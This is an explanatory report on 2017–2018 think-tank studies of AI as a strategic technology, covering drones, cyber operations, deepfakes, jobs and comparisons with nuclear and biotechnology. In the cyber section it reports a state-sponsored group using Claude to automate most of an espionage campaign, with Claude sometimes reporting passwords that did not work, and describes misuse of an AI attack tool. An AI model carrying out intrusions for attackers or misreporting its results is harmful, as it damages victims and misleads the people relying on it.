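# National Security Think-Tank Studies of AI as a Strategic Technology, 2017 to 2018

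## The studies, their sponsors and the AI of the time

In 2017 and 2018 three American research institutions published studies on how artificial intelligence (AI) would affect the power and security of states. The Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs is a research centre at the Harvard Kennedy School, the university's school of government. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank that works on defence and foreign policy and employs many former Pentagon officials. The RAND Corporation is an older and much larger non-profit organisation whose analysts developed much of American nuclear strategy during the Cold War. The studies differ in subject and tone, but all treat AI as a strategic technology, one that states see as a source of national power and therefore try to lead in, protect or deny to rivals.

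Other people at the time described the same software as a consumer product, a threat to jobs, or an engineering problem in which a machine does something its makers did not intend. Social scientists call such a description a framing, because it selects which problems, causes and remedies count. Someone who adopts the security framing, which treats AI mainly as a matter of national power, rivalry and defence, will worry about a rival's research budget and want a bigger one at home, while someone concerned with accidents will probably ask about testing first.

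### Who wrote the studies, and who paid

The first study was Greg Allen and Taniel Chan's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, from the Belfer Center, which compared AI with nuclear weapons, aircraft, computing and biotechnology to draw lessons for American policy. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) used Chinese-language sources to work out how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, expected to use AI. Geist and Lohn's RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), examined whether AI could upset the nuclear balance by 2040. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, examined which countries stood to gain from AI. It appeared in an academic journal, the Texas National Security Review, but Horowitz was also writing for CNAS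 during the same months.

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, wrote about accidents and loss of control in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018). CNAS finished with a three-part introduction for policymakers, also published in 2018. The first part, *Artificial Intelligence*, is a primer on the technology. *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* covers its uses in security work, and *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* covers rivalry between states.

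| Date | Study | Client or funder on record |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Allen and Chan, Belfer Center | Client: Jason Matheny, director of IARPA |
| November 2017 | Kania, for CNAS | None named in the acknowledgements |
| April 2018 | Geist and Lohn, for RAND | RAND's own funds |
| 15 May 2018 | Horowitz, journal article | None named in the author's note |
| 30 May 2018 | Danzig, for CNAS | Open Philanthropy, $260,000 |
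| 19 June, 10 July and 25 July 2018 | Three-part series, CNAS | Part of a CNAS programme on AI and global security |

Allen and Chan worked on behalf of Jason Matheny, who then directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) and later ran RAND. IARPA funds research that the American intelligence agencies may one day use. Matheny explained in an interview, Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future*, that agencies of this type concentrate on high-risk projects. Nearly all of Allen and Chan's eleven recommendations are tasks for named parts of the government, which reflects having an official as their client. One recommendation is more money for basic AI research at four agencies, including IARPA, so the advice was not disinterested, though it may well have been right.

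Danzig, by contrast, had a draft before he had a funder. In August 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants to reduce what it calls global catastrophic risks, gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could revise and publish the manuscript, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. In *Center for a New American Security — Technological Risks and National Security*, the foundation explained that it broadly shared his view that the national security community should think more about accidents, and that it thought a former Navy Secretary was a particularly good person to make that case. Officials from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sat on the panel when CNAS launched the report on 4 June 2018. That September the foundation gave another $400,352 so that Danzig could take the argument to more American officials and to security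 leaders abroad, as it explained in *Center for a New American Security — Outreach on Technological Risk*.

RAND had no outside client for its study. Its Center for Global Risk and Security started the project, and Geist and Lohn based the study on three workshops in May and June 2017, with 16, 19 and 15 participants. Nuclear specialists and AI researchers attended, and the last workshop also included people from the Army, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the State Department. Geist and Lohn did not name the participants, so outsiders cannot check who held which opinion. Gifts and operating income paid for the study, as they did for the wider project described in RAND's *Security 2040* (2018). RAND earns much of its operating income from government contracts, so it is slightly generous to say that it used its "own funds".

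Little is recorded about the remaining studies. CNAS presented its three-part series as part of a multi-year initiative. Robert Work, Deputy Secretary of Defense until the summer of 2017, wrote the preface. He wanted the series to guide a task force on AI and national security that he co-chaired with Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon University. CNAS had launched the task force in March 2018, at the briefing recorded in its *Transcript* (2018).

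These publications came from a small circle of people, so when two or three of them agree that AI is more like electricity than like a weapon, they are not independent opinions. When the Belfer study came out, *AI Could Revolutionize War as much as Nukes*, by the journalist Tom Simonite (2017), already introduced Allen as a CNAS fellow. Allen, Horowitz and Kania then wrote the last part of the CNAS series with Paul Scharre, who ran the think tank's technology programme.

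### What AI could do

The studies came out years before the chatbots that most people now associate with AI. The AI of the time was narrow, meaning that each system was built for one limited task, such as recognising images or playing the board game Go. Most of the recent progress had come from machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data instead of following rules that programmers write out for the task.

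CNAS explained machine learning with the example of an apple and a tomato. Both are round, red and shiny with a green stem on top, so it is hard to write a rule that tells them apart. Machine learning instead uses a neural network, which consists of layers of simple connected units loosely inspired by nerve cells. Engineers show the network many labelled pictures of each fruit, and it adjusts the strength of its connections until its answers match the labels. It can then sort unlabelled pictures. ImageNet, the standard collection for image recognition, held over 14 million labelled images, and by 2016 the best systems beat people on the benchmark.

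Go was the other showpiece. The game has about 10^170 possible positions, compared with at most 10^50 in chess, so no computer can win by working through them all. AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, learned from 30 million human moves and then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games, by playing 4.9 million games against itself.

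CNAS openly described the serious limits of these systems. In December 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaZero, a single algorithm that could learn Go, chess or the Japanese game shogi. But its engineers had to train a separate version for each game, and no version could use what another had learned. A network trained on a second task usually lost its ability to do the first, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. CNAS also called the systems "brittle", because one that outperformed people at a task could do badly as soon as the setting changed. There were some signs of wider ability. In February 2018 DeepMind trained one system on 30 tasks in a simulated environment, and it learned new tasks without forgetting earlier ones.

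Experts disagreed about what would come next. Horowitz cited surveys in which only half of AI researchers expected a machine to be able to write a best-selling book by 2049. Horowitz and Kania both confined themselves to narrow AI, Horowitz on the grounds that narrow applications were the most likely to affect armed forces over the next two decades. That judgment now looks too cautious, because within about five years single language models could write essays, translate and program, and the line between narrow and general systems had become hard to draw.

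Even narrow image recognition was enough to interest a defence ministry. Horowitz pointed out that software for tagging holiday photographs does essentially the same job as software for picking out objects in drone footage. A technology with both civilian and military uses is called dual-use. Horowitz and CNAS also called AI a general-purpose technology, or "enabling technology", meaning one that improves many other technologies across an economy, as electricity did. A jet engine is dual-use but not general-purpose, though people sometimes confuse the two terms.

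### The Pentagon's search for an advantage

The Pentagon had taken up AI some years before the think tanks did. In November 2014 the Secretary of Defense, Chuck Hagel, announced a programme that officials later called the Third Offset, and his deputy, Robert Work, became its main advocate. In Pentagon usage, an offset is a technical lead that makes up for an enemy's greater numbers. In the 1950s American planners relied on nuclear weapons to balance the size of the Soviet army. The Second Offset, begun in the 1970s, gave the United States stealth aircraft and satellite-guided precision weapons.

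CNAS counted the result among the most sustainable first-mover advantages in modern military history. A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain from developing or adopting a technology before others do. Other countries needed decades to master the American capabilities. By 2014 the Pentagon could see that lead shrinking, and it wanted another. According to Kania, it was looking in AI, robotics, autonomous guidance and control, advanced computing and big data.

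Two summer studies in 2016 provided some analysis to support the programme. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts who advise the department, studied autonomous systems and urged the Pentagon to adopt them faster, partly because adversaries would. The Office of Net Assessment, a small Pentagon office that compares the long-term military strength of the United States and its rivals, held a summer study on AI. That study's influence is harder to trace, though Daniels and Chang acknowledged in *National Power After AI* (2021) that their work had benefited directly from it.

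The first practical step was Project Maven, which Work set up in April 2017 as the opening project of a new "Algorithmic Warfare" team. Drones were recording far more video than military analysts could watch, and Maven was meant to automate some of that work with image recognition. This was a modest use of AI, well within what the technology could already do. Allen and Chan, writing in the same months, gave satellite image analysis as an example of labour-intensive work that existing machine learning could largely take over.

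Maven also showed that the Pentagon had to rely on outsiders for AI, a difficulty the Second Offset had not had. Stealth is useful only to armed forces, and defence money paid for it. Most advances in AI, however, came from companies and universities, and private spending on the field far exceeded the government's, as the Belfer Center noted. The Pentagon therefore asked Google for help with Maven, and Google staff soon protested against the work. Horowitz also doubted that the department's spending matched its speeches. He cited the Navy, which had put its drone money into an aircraft for refuelling piloted jets when it could have had a stealthy armed drone.

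### AlphaGo, Beijing's plan and Putin's sentence

Kania found that PLA researchers followed the American Third Offset closely in their writings, and that the PLA feared a "technological surprise attack" and a new "generational gap" between its forces and the American ones. The PLA had already fallen behind once, when the United States brought information technology into warfare.

According to Kania, AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol influenced Chinese military thinking about AI more than anything else. Go is an ancient Chinese game, and AlphaGo later beat China's top players too. After the match against Lee, the PLA held high-level seminars and symposiums on it. Influential strategists took the result as proof that a machine could handle the kind of complex analysis and planning that war demands, and might do it better than a person.

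This inference is weak. In Go both players see the whole board, as CNAS noted when explaining why poker is harder for a machine, but commanders seldom have such complete information. Some PLA writers warned their colleagues that AI was not "all powerful". Kania was cautious about her evidence. She worked from open sources, found no formal PLA strategy for AI, and thought that officers probably disagreed among themselves. Still, her sources show that people close to the top of the PLA took the match very seriously.

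The Chinese government released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018). In it, the government called AI "a strategic technology that will lead the future" and a new focus of international competition. It aimed to make China the world's "premier" centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion. It intended the military to use AI to support commanders' decisions, in war-gaming and simulation, and in defence equipment. China was also pursuing military-civil fusion, a national policy of sharing research and resources between civilian industry and the armed forces, so American readers had reason to expect that progress at a company like Baidu would reach the PLA.

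AlphaGo probably added urgency to a Chinese AI policy that, by Kania's chronology, was already under way. The head of Baidu called for a national "China Brain" project in 2015, before the match, and the government put robotics and intelligent manufacturing into its industrial plan that May. More plans followed in May and August 2016. But China was not as far along as its targets suggested. It lagged in AI chips, and according to LinkedIn figures it had about 50,000 people in AI jobs in early 2017, compared with 850,000 in the United States.

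Less than two months after the plan came out, Vladimir Putin spoke about AI to Russian pupils at the start of the school year. He called it the future of all humankind, with great opportunities and threats that are hard to foresee, and said, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." The speech is weak evidence of Russian policy, because he was talking to schoolchildren and announced no programme. CNAS reported that Russia was investing in AI and robotics, mostly for its armed forces, but it treated the United States and China as the leaders.

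Putin's remark still spread, and it found a receptive American audience. Work and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, were comparing the contest over AI to the race to the moon, and Schmidt wanted a national strategy to match, which China had by then and the United States did not. Scharre put the Chinese plan and Putin's remark on the first page of his preface to Kania's study, Horowitz opened his article with Putin, and CNAS quoted him in the first and third parts of its series.

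Neither event prompted the earliest work. Wired published Simonite's article on the Belfer study on 19 July 2017, one day before Beijing released its plan, and Geist and Lohn held the last of their workshops on 9 June.

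## How AI was expected to change military, information and economic power

In the first part of the Belfer study, Allen and Chan argued that AI would change national security through its effects on military, information and economic superiority. Military superiority is the ability to win fights, including those inside computer networks. Information superiority is the ability to collect and interpret data better than a rival, and to mislead that rival. Economic superiority matters largely because a strong economy pays for the other two.

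The reasoning is much the same for military, information and economic power. When software can do work that used to require scarce experts or expensive equipment, the work becomes cheap. Rich states then gain new abilities, while poor states, criminals and armed groups gain abilities that only rich states had. Allen and Chan illustrated this with short scenarios. They seldom gave a date or a probability, so some of the scenarios are still hard to check.

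The second part of the CNAS series, which Allen helped write, covers similar ground to the Belfer study. It lists uses of AI, grouped by the kind of official who might want them, rather than presenting scenarios.

| Field | Uses on the CNAS list |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finding software flaws; testing new software for known weaknesses; tailoring fraudulent emails to one victim |
| Information | Targeted propaganda and forged recordings; detecting bots and false stories |
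| Financial measures | Spotting money laundering and the financing of weapons programmes |
| Defence | Sorting drone video; inventing ways to jam radio signals; making decoys; predicting equipment failures |
| Intelligence | Transcribing and translating; linking scattered reports; exposing agents who travel under false names |
| Homeland security | Screening luggage; watching borders; advising firefighters |
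| Diplomacy and aid | Translating; guarding embassies; monitoring elections; warning of crop failures |

Many of these uses were routine, and those have probably held up best. Banks, for example, have to report suspicious transactions, but one study that CNAS cited found that 80 to 90 per cent of the reports had no value. Software that raised fewer false alarms would save investigators time without any breakthrough in AI. Other uses were more doubtful. CNAS suggested that machines could spot nervous travellers at a border from their expressions, but *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) found that faces are an unreliable guide to what people feel.

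In its list, CNAS also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at language. AI systems were poor at reading comprehension in 2018, so CNAS treated summarising transcripts as a future use, but language models now do it routinely.

### Long-range drones for weak states and armed groups

For most of the twentieth century, a precise strike on a target hundreds of kilometres away required an air force or a missile programme. Allen and Chan thought that parcel companies might unintentionally remove this requirement. Delivering goods by drone requires a cheap aircraft that can fly a long way and find an address without a pilot, and the same aircraft carrying explosives would be a crude cruise missile. In their scenario, this would give weak states and armed groups long-range precision strike. Islamic State fighters were already dropping grenades from shop-bought drones in Mosul, but those drones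 flew only a few kilometres and a person had to steer each one.

Armed groups now have such weapons. On 19 July 2024 the Houthi movement in Yemen flew an explosive drone into an apartment building in Tel Aviv, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, and killed a man. States with weak air forces have used drones on a larger scale. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from lorries parked near Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials put the number at about 20, of which about 10 were beyond repair.

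But AI has contributed less to this than Allen and Chan expected. The Houthis' long-range drones rely largely on designs and parts from Iran, a friendly government, and not on parcel companies. A long-range drone also needs little intelligence to hit a target that stays still. Russia's Geran, which is based on an Iranian model and costs tens of thousands of dollars by most estimates, uses satellite navigation to reach coordinates that its crew enters before launch. Russia launched about 810 drones and decoys at Ukraine in a single night in September 2025.

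AI helps more in the last few hundred metres of a short-range attack, where jamming often cuts the link between drone and pilot. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, a large gain even if the estimate is rough.

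CNAS had instead expected one AI system to try to send signals while another tried to jam them, with both improving through practice, as AlphaGo Zero had. On the Ukrainian front, both sides also found a much simpler answer to jamming, a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable and so needs no radio link.

The drone forecast was right about who would get the weapons, but its explanation has so far proved mostly wrong. It also suggested that cheap drones would favor the weaker side. Russia has built them in enormous numbers too, and a bigger industry is still an advantage in a war that uses up millions of drones.

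### Cyber operations with fewer experts

Allen and Chan also expected hacking to get cheaper. They were thinking of "advanced persistent threats", in which a skilled team, usually working for a government, breaks into a network and stays there unnoticed for months. The team has to find a way in, move between machines, steal passwords and copy files. If software could do most of this, Allen and Chan reasoned, it might end up for sale on the black market.

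CNAS expected narrow AI to give better attack programs to "script kiddies", the security term for amateurs who can run other people's programs but cannot write their own. Individuals and small groups could then attempt attacks that had once required a large company or a state.

The evidence for this in 2018 was suggestive at best. In August 2016 DARPA held the Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest in which machines attacked each other's software and repaired their own without human help. The contest impressed the Pentagon enough to start Project Voltron, intended to scan and patch software across the armed forces. But CNAS acknowledged that the machines mostly followed rules written by programmers and used little machine learning.

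Research on "fuzzing" at Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was a better sign of what was coming. Fuzzing means feeding a program randomly altered files until one exposes a flaw. The researchers trained neural networks on earlier attempts to predict which parts of a file were worth altering. CNAS noted that attackers and defenders could both use the method.

In September 2025, the AI company Anthropic detected a largely automated espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that its model, Claude, had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

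A year later the tools were free. Artex is an open-source program for penetration testing, in which an organisation has specialists attack its own systems to find weak points. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a digest of reporting by The Hacker News, Artex came out in July 2026 and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October. That was evidently too late, because most of the 8,427 exposed Artex control panels in one count first appeared after that date. Some of those panels belonged to researchers and legitimate testers.

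One victim was the European Commission, which noticed the first signs of an attack on 22 October. *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attack disrupted payroll, leave requests and other staff systems for more than ten days. The Commission would not name the tool, but Politico reported that the EU's own security team had identified it as Artex. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026), this was the first time the EU had reported a cyberattack with an AI tool.

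In May 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged that AI would "almost certainly" make parts of an intrusion more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. On 3 November 2026 its head, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. At that point, experts could see a surge in newly discovered flaws but no matching surge in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

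Three weeks later the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This is a little hard to reconcile with the earlier statement, though victims may have been slow to report.

In the United States, the FBI reached a similar view. On 5 December its *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described Artex as one example of a broader shift to "largely automated cyberattacks", which run from the first survey of a network to the theft of its data. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, explained that the title uses "super intelligence" because federal agencies write that term for AI under an executive order. The FBI gave no count of incidents, so the size of the increase is still unclear.

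This is the Belfer forecast that has held up best. Software now does much of what a team of experts used to do, and attackers did not need a black market to get it. But the tools that have spread so far are cruder than an advanced persistent threat, which can stay hidden for months. The NCSC found that they are noisy and therefore easy to detect, though it warned that later versions might be stealthier. People also still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

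The tools also exploit old weaknesses. CNAS pointed out in 2018 that many attacks rely on well-known flaws that designers neglected to fix, and the NCSC said in November 2026 that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

It is less clear whether automation favours attack or defence. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to gain more in the short term, because nobody can yet rely on fully automatic defences. But defenders are using AI too. Large suppliers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand in one month.

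### Surveillance, forgery and trust

Allen and Chan expected AI to both help and hinder information superiority. Phones, cameras and satellites produce far more data than analysts can read. If machines read it for them, governments should know more easily what is going on. But the same technology also makes it easier to lie, because it can fabricate data.

One of Allen and Chan's scenarios took the first tendency to its limit. Surveillance would become so good that guerrillas and terrorists could no longer prepare an attack without leaving traces a state could find, and guerrilla warfare would end. This has not happened. Israel kept Gaza under very close surveillance, but Hamas still surprised it on 7 October 2023. The Israeli failure had more to do with how officers interpreted the warnings than with a shortage of them, and the scenario barely allows for such mistakes.

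The scenario, in which AI ruins armed groups, is also in some tension with the one about drones, in which AI arms them. Both could be true of different groups, but the study gives no way to tell which effect would be larger.

Forgery received more attention, and CNAS's forecast about it was the most precise in either study. In July 2018, even people with no training could still notice that a "deepfake", a forged recording made with AI, looked or sounded wrong. CNAS judged that deepfakes would probably be able to fool untrained people in less than five years, meaning before July 2023.

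Later experiments found that people often failed to detect AI forgeries. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) tested 210 people on a mixture of real and forged videos. They judged about 58 per cent correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and overestimated their ability. People did somewhat better with voices. In *Warning: Humans Cannot Reliably Detect Speech Deepfakes* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023), 529 listeners caught 73 per cent of the forged clips. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled 56 papers on images, text, audio and video and found an average detection rate of 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error that included 50 per cent.

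Laboratory studies may overstate or understate how well people detect fake clips in ordinary life. Participants know that some clips are fake, which makes them more suspicious than usual, but they are usually watching strangers and cannot call the speaker to check. There is also evidence from outside the laboratory. CNAS had predicted that fraudsters would move from email to phone calls and video conferences, and in early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with forged versions of colleagues.

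CNAS also thought that forgeries might fool experts and detection software within "a few years". This prediction has partly come true. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on forgeries that had circulated online in 2024 and found that the best open-source programs did far worse than on older test sets. For video, their score on a standard measure of accuracy fell by half. Commercial programs did better, and trained forensic analysts did better still.

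CNAS's larger claim was that easily faked recordings could lead to the "end of truth", with each political camp retreating to its own version of events. It gave the example of Richard Nixon, who kept enough support in the Senate to stay in office through two years of investigative reporting on Watergate and lost it only when the tapes came out. If anyone can fake a tape, a future president can claim that a real one is fake.

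In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) told American adults about real political scandals and, in some cases, added the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when people had read about the scandal but did little when they had seen it on video, so recordings still worked as proof. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, and recordings might be weaker proof today. CNAS never said what would count as reaching the "end of truth", so that forecast was too vague to test.

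### Jobs and the "resource curse"

Allen and Chan suggested that automation could bring developed countries something like the "resource curse", economists' term for the way that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up with poor government and slow growth. One explanation for the curse is that a government living on oil money does not depend on taxing its citizens' earnings, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Similarly, if machines produce most of the wealth, a government could live on taxes from the machines' owners, and the rest of the population would lose its bargaining power.

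The argument depends on AI replacing a great deal of labour, and in 2018 nobody could say how much. The estimates CNAS collected varied widely. The consultancy McKinsey's middle estimate was 400 million jobs displaced worldwide by 2030, and its highest was 800 million. Frey and Osborne, two Oxford researchers, thought that 47 per cent of American workers might be at risk by about 2030, while a study of 32 developed countries put 14 per cent of jobs at high risk. The research firm Forrester expected 24.7 million jobs to be lost and 14 million created by 2027. The Belfer study and CNAS both quoted Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, who thought that a third of American men aged 25 to 54 might be out of work by 2050.

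In its own analysis, CNAS combined McKinsey's figures for each industry with official data on workers' ages. It concluded that automation would hit the youngest American workers hardest, especially those under 25, because they do more routine work and often have less education. CNAS saw one advantage in this, which was that young people have the most time to go back to college.

Eight years later, the employment problems do seem to be among young workers, though the studies disagree about the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but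 total employment has not visibly dropped. In Canada, however, the national statistics office found that hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics (2026) in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. That suggests a weak economy or some other cause.

CNAS was probably right about the age group but seems less right about the reason, because the exposed jobs include programming and other work that graduates do. Today's language models are good at the sort of task that college used to prepare people for, so "go back to college" is weaker advice than it was in 2018.

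Mass unemployment has not arrived. The estimates for 2027 and 2030 still have some time to run, and Summers's has more than twenty years.

The resource curse is harder to judge. One part of it, a shift of income from workers to owners, can be measured. Pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, as International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...* (2026), and the year was on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929. AI may be only one of several causes. The political part, in which governments stop needing their citizens, would take decades to show and has no obvious measure.

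CNAS's version of the resource curse was even harder to test. It listed the curse as one of six scenarios and described it only as a state in which measures such as a basic income fail to make people better off. The other five were general abundance, rising inequality, mass unemployment, a generation of upheaval followed by stability, and decline for countries that resist AI. The six scenarios cover almost anything that could happen, so almost no outcome could prove the list wrong.

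### A small country with a growing lead

In the industrial age, a powerful state needed a large population to work in its factories and fill its army. Allen and Chan thought AI would make population less important. If machines do the work and much of the fighting, a small country with a clear lead in AI could "punch far above its weight". Its lead might also grow each year, because better AI would make the country richer and speed up its research, including research on AI.

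This has not happened to any small country. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from American companies, and the best open models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies. The United States and China are the world's two largest economies. The main reason is probably cost. Allen and Chan thought of AI mostly as software, which a small, well-educated country can write as well as a large one. The leading systems now depend on huge data centres, and only a few companies can raise the money for them.

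The unusual leverage that some small places have over AI comes from hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Both companies built their positions over decades, before the current AI boom. Neither the Netherlands nor Taiwan has turned that leverage into a lead in AI models.

The military half of the argument has a little more support. Ukraine, with roughly a quarter of Russia's population, has used drones to hold ground where it lacked enough infantry, but it is still severely short of soldiers.

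## Comparing AI with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology

After discussing what AI might do, Allen and Chan used the second part of the Belfer study to consider how the American government should manage it. The government had already dealt with several technologies that changed war, and they hoped to learn from its record which policies work. They chose four cases: nuclear technology, aerospace, cyber (computers, networks and the means of attacking them) and biotechnology.

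They began by describing each technology on five dimensions:

- destructive potential, or how much harm it can do
- cost, meaning the money needed to develop and use it
- complexity, meaning the expertise needed
- dual-use potential
- difficulty of espionage and monitoring, or how hard it is for one state to find out what another is doing

Next they identified how the government had managed each technology and judged the results against three goals, which the Belfer Center lists as preserving American technological leadership, supporting peaceful and commercial use, and mitigating catastrophic risk. Finally, they described AI on the same five dimensions and drew lessons for it from the older cases.

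Apart from destructive potential, the dimensions mostly measure how hard a technology is to control. If a technology is expensive, complicated and easy to see, few people can make it and inspectors can find those who do. Civilian uses make control harder, because any restriction also hurts people who have no interest in weapons.

### Four technologies and how Washington managed them

The table below gives each technology a rough rating on each of the five dimensions, based on its general history. These ratings are not Allen and Chan's.

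| | Nuclear | Aerospace | Cyber | Biotechnology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive potential | Extreme | High | Moderate so far | Potentially extreme |
| Cost | Very high | High | Low for most attacks | Low to moderate |
| Complexity | High | High | Varies widely | High for weapons |
| Dual-use potential | Moderate | High | Very high | Very high |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Moderate | Fairly low | Very high | Very high |

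Nuclear technology began as a government monopoly. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. In 1946 Congress put nuclear materials and research under a government commission, and it did not let private companies build power stations until 1954.

Secrecy preserved the American nuclear monopoly only until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb built with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. An American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the test within days, which is a good reason to rate nuclear activity as easier to monitor than cyber or biological work. Uranium plants and reactors are also large and hard to disguise.

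The nuclear record on catastrophic risk is mixed, and some of the success is probably luck. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nine states have them today, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared in 1963. But in 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which went through most of the steps needed to explode.

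In aerospace, the government was a customer, research sponsor and safety regulator, while private companies built the aircraft. Aerospace rates high on dual-use potential because military and civilian work benefited each other. For example, Boeing developed the 707 airliner and the Air Force's KC-135 tanker from the same prototype. After a series of mid-air collisions, Congress created a federal aviation agency in 1958, and flying became very safe.

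Simonite began his article on the Belfer study with an 1899 treaty in which the great powers banned the military use of aircraft. They allowed it to lapse five years later. Allen told him, "Some technologies are so powerful as to be irresistible." The example is a little weaker than it sounds, because nobody had yet flown an aeroplane in 1899. The powers had therefore given up very little, and they had no experience of checking whether others kept the promise.

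In cyber, the Pentagon paid for the ARPANET, the network that grew into the internet, and then largely left the field to companies and universities. The government controlled encryption more tightly, treating it as a weapon for export purposes until industry pressure led it to drop most of the limits in 2000. Meanwhile, the intelligence agencies developed their own tools for cyberattacks.

This approach gave the United States the world's leading software industry and very poor security. In 1988 one student's program disabled perhaps a tenth of the computers on the internet, which strongly supports rating cyber attacks as cheap. In 2015 the government admitted that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people. Two months before the Belfer study came out, the WannaCry attack shut down computers in British hospitals using a tool leaked from the National Security Agency.

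In biotechnology, the American government gave up weapons but continued research. President Nixon ended the biological weapons programme in 1969, and an international convention banned such weapons in 1972. Biologists paused some experiments on combining DNA from different organisms, met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree on precautions, and soon afterwards worked under federal guidelines attached to research funding.

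The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a much larger weapons programme. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders could not prove otherwise for more than a decade, so biotechnology deserves its rating for difficulty of monitoring. The complexity of biotechnology has offered some protection. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but it failed to make an effective biological weapon and turned to nerve gas.

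Judged on the same history, the American government's results look roughly like this:

| | Main approach | Keeping the lead | Peaceful use | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | State monopoly, later licensed industry and treaties | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Aerospace | Military contracts, public research, safety rules | Good | Good | Good in civil flying, poor in war |
| Cyber | Early public money, then light regulation | Good | Good | Poor |
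| Biotechnology | No weapons, rules attached to research funds | Good | Good | Good so far, but hard to verify |

The US government seems to have done better at promoting technological leadership and commercial use than at preventing disasters, perhaps because companies had their own reasons to pursue the first two. But the scores for risk are the least reliable, because a policy can be reckless for decades without anything going wrong.

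### AI as a "worst-case scenario"

Allen and Chan described AI in the same way and called it a potential "worst-case scenario". They thought that its destructive potential was high, that civilian and military work drew on the same people and equipment, and that AI development would be hard to monitor because it had "few if any physical markers". Cost and complexity varied, since original research needed large budgets and scarce talent, but anyone could copy finished software for almost nothing.

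Each of the older technologies has had at least one limit that helped governments. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large plants, and advanced aircraft are expensive. Cyberattacks have so far done much less damage than bombs, and biological weapons have proved difficult to make. Allen and Chan feared that AI might combine the destructiveness of the most dangerous technologies with the cheapness and invisibility of software.

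They also considered superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field, and thought it speculative but plausible that such a system could threaten humanity's existence. The single rating for "destructive potential" therefore covers outcomes ranging from better spy software to human extinction, though a government would presumably prepare for them in different ways.

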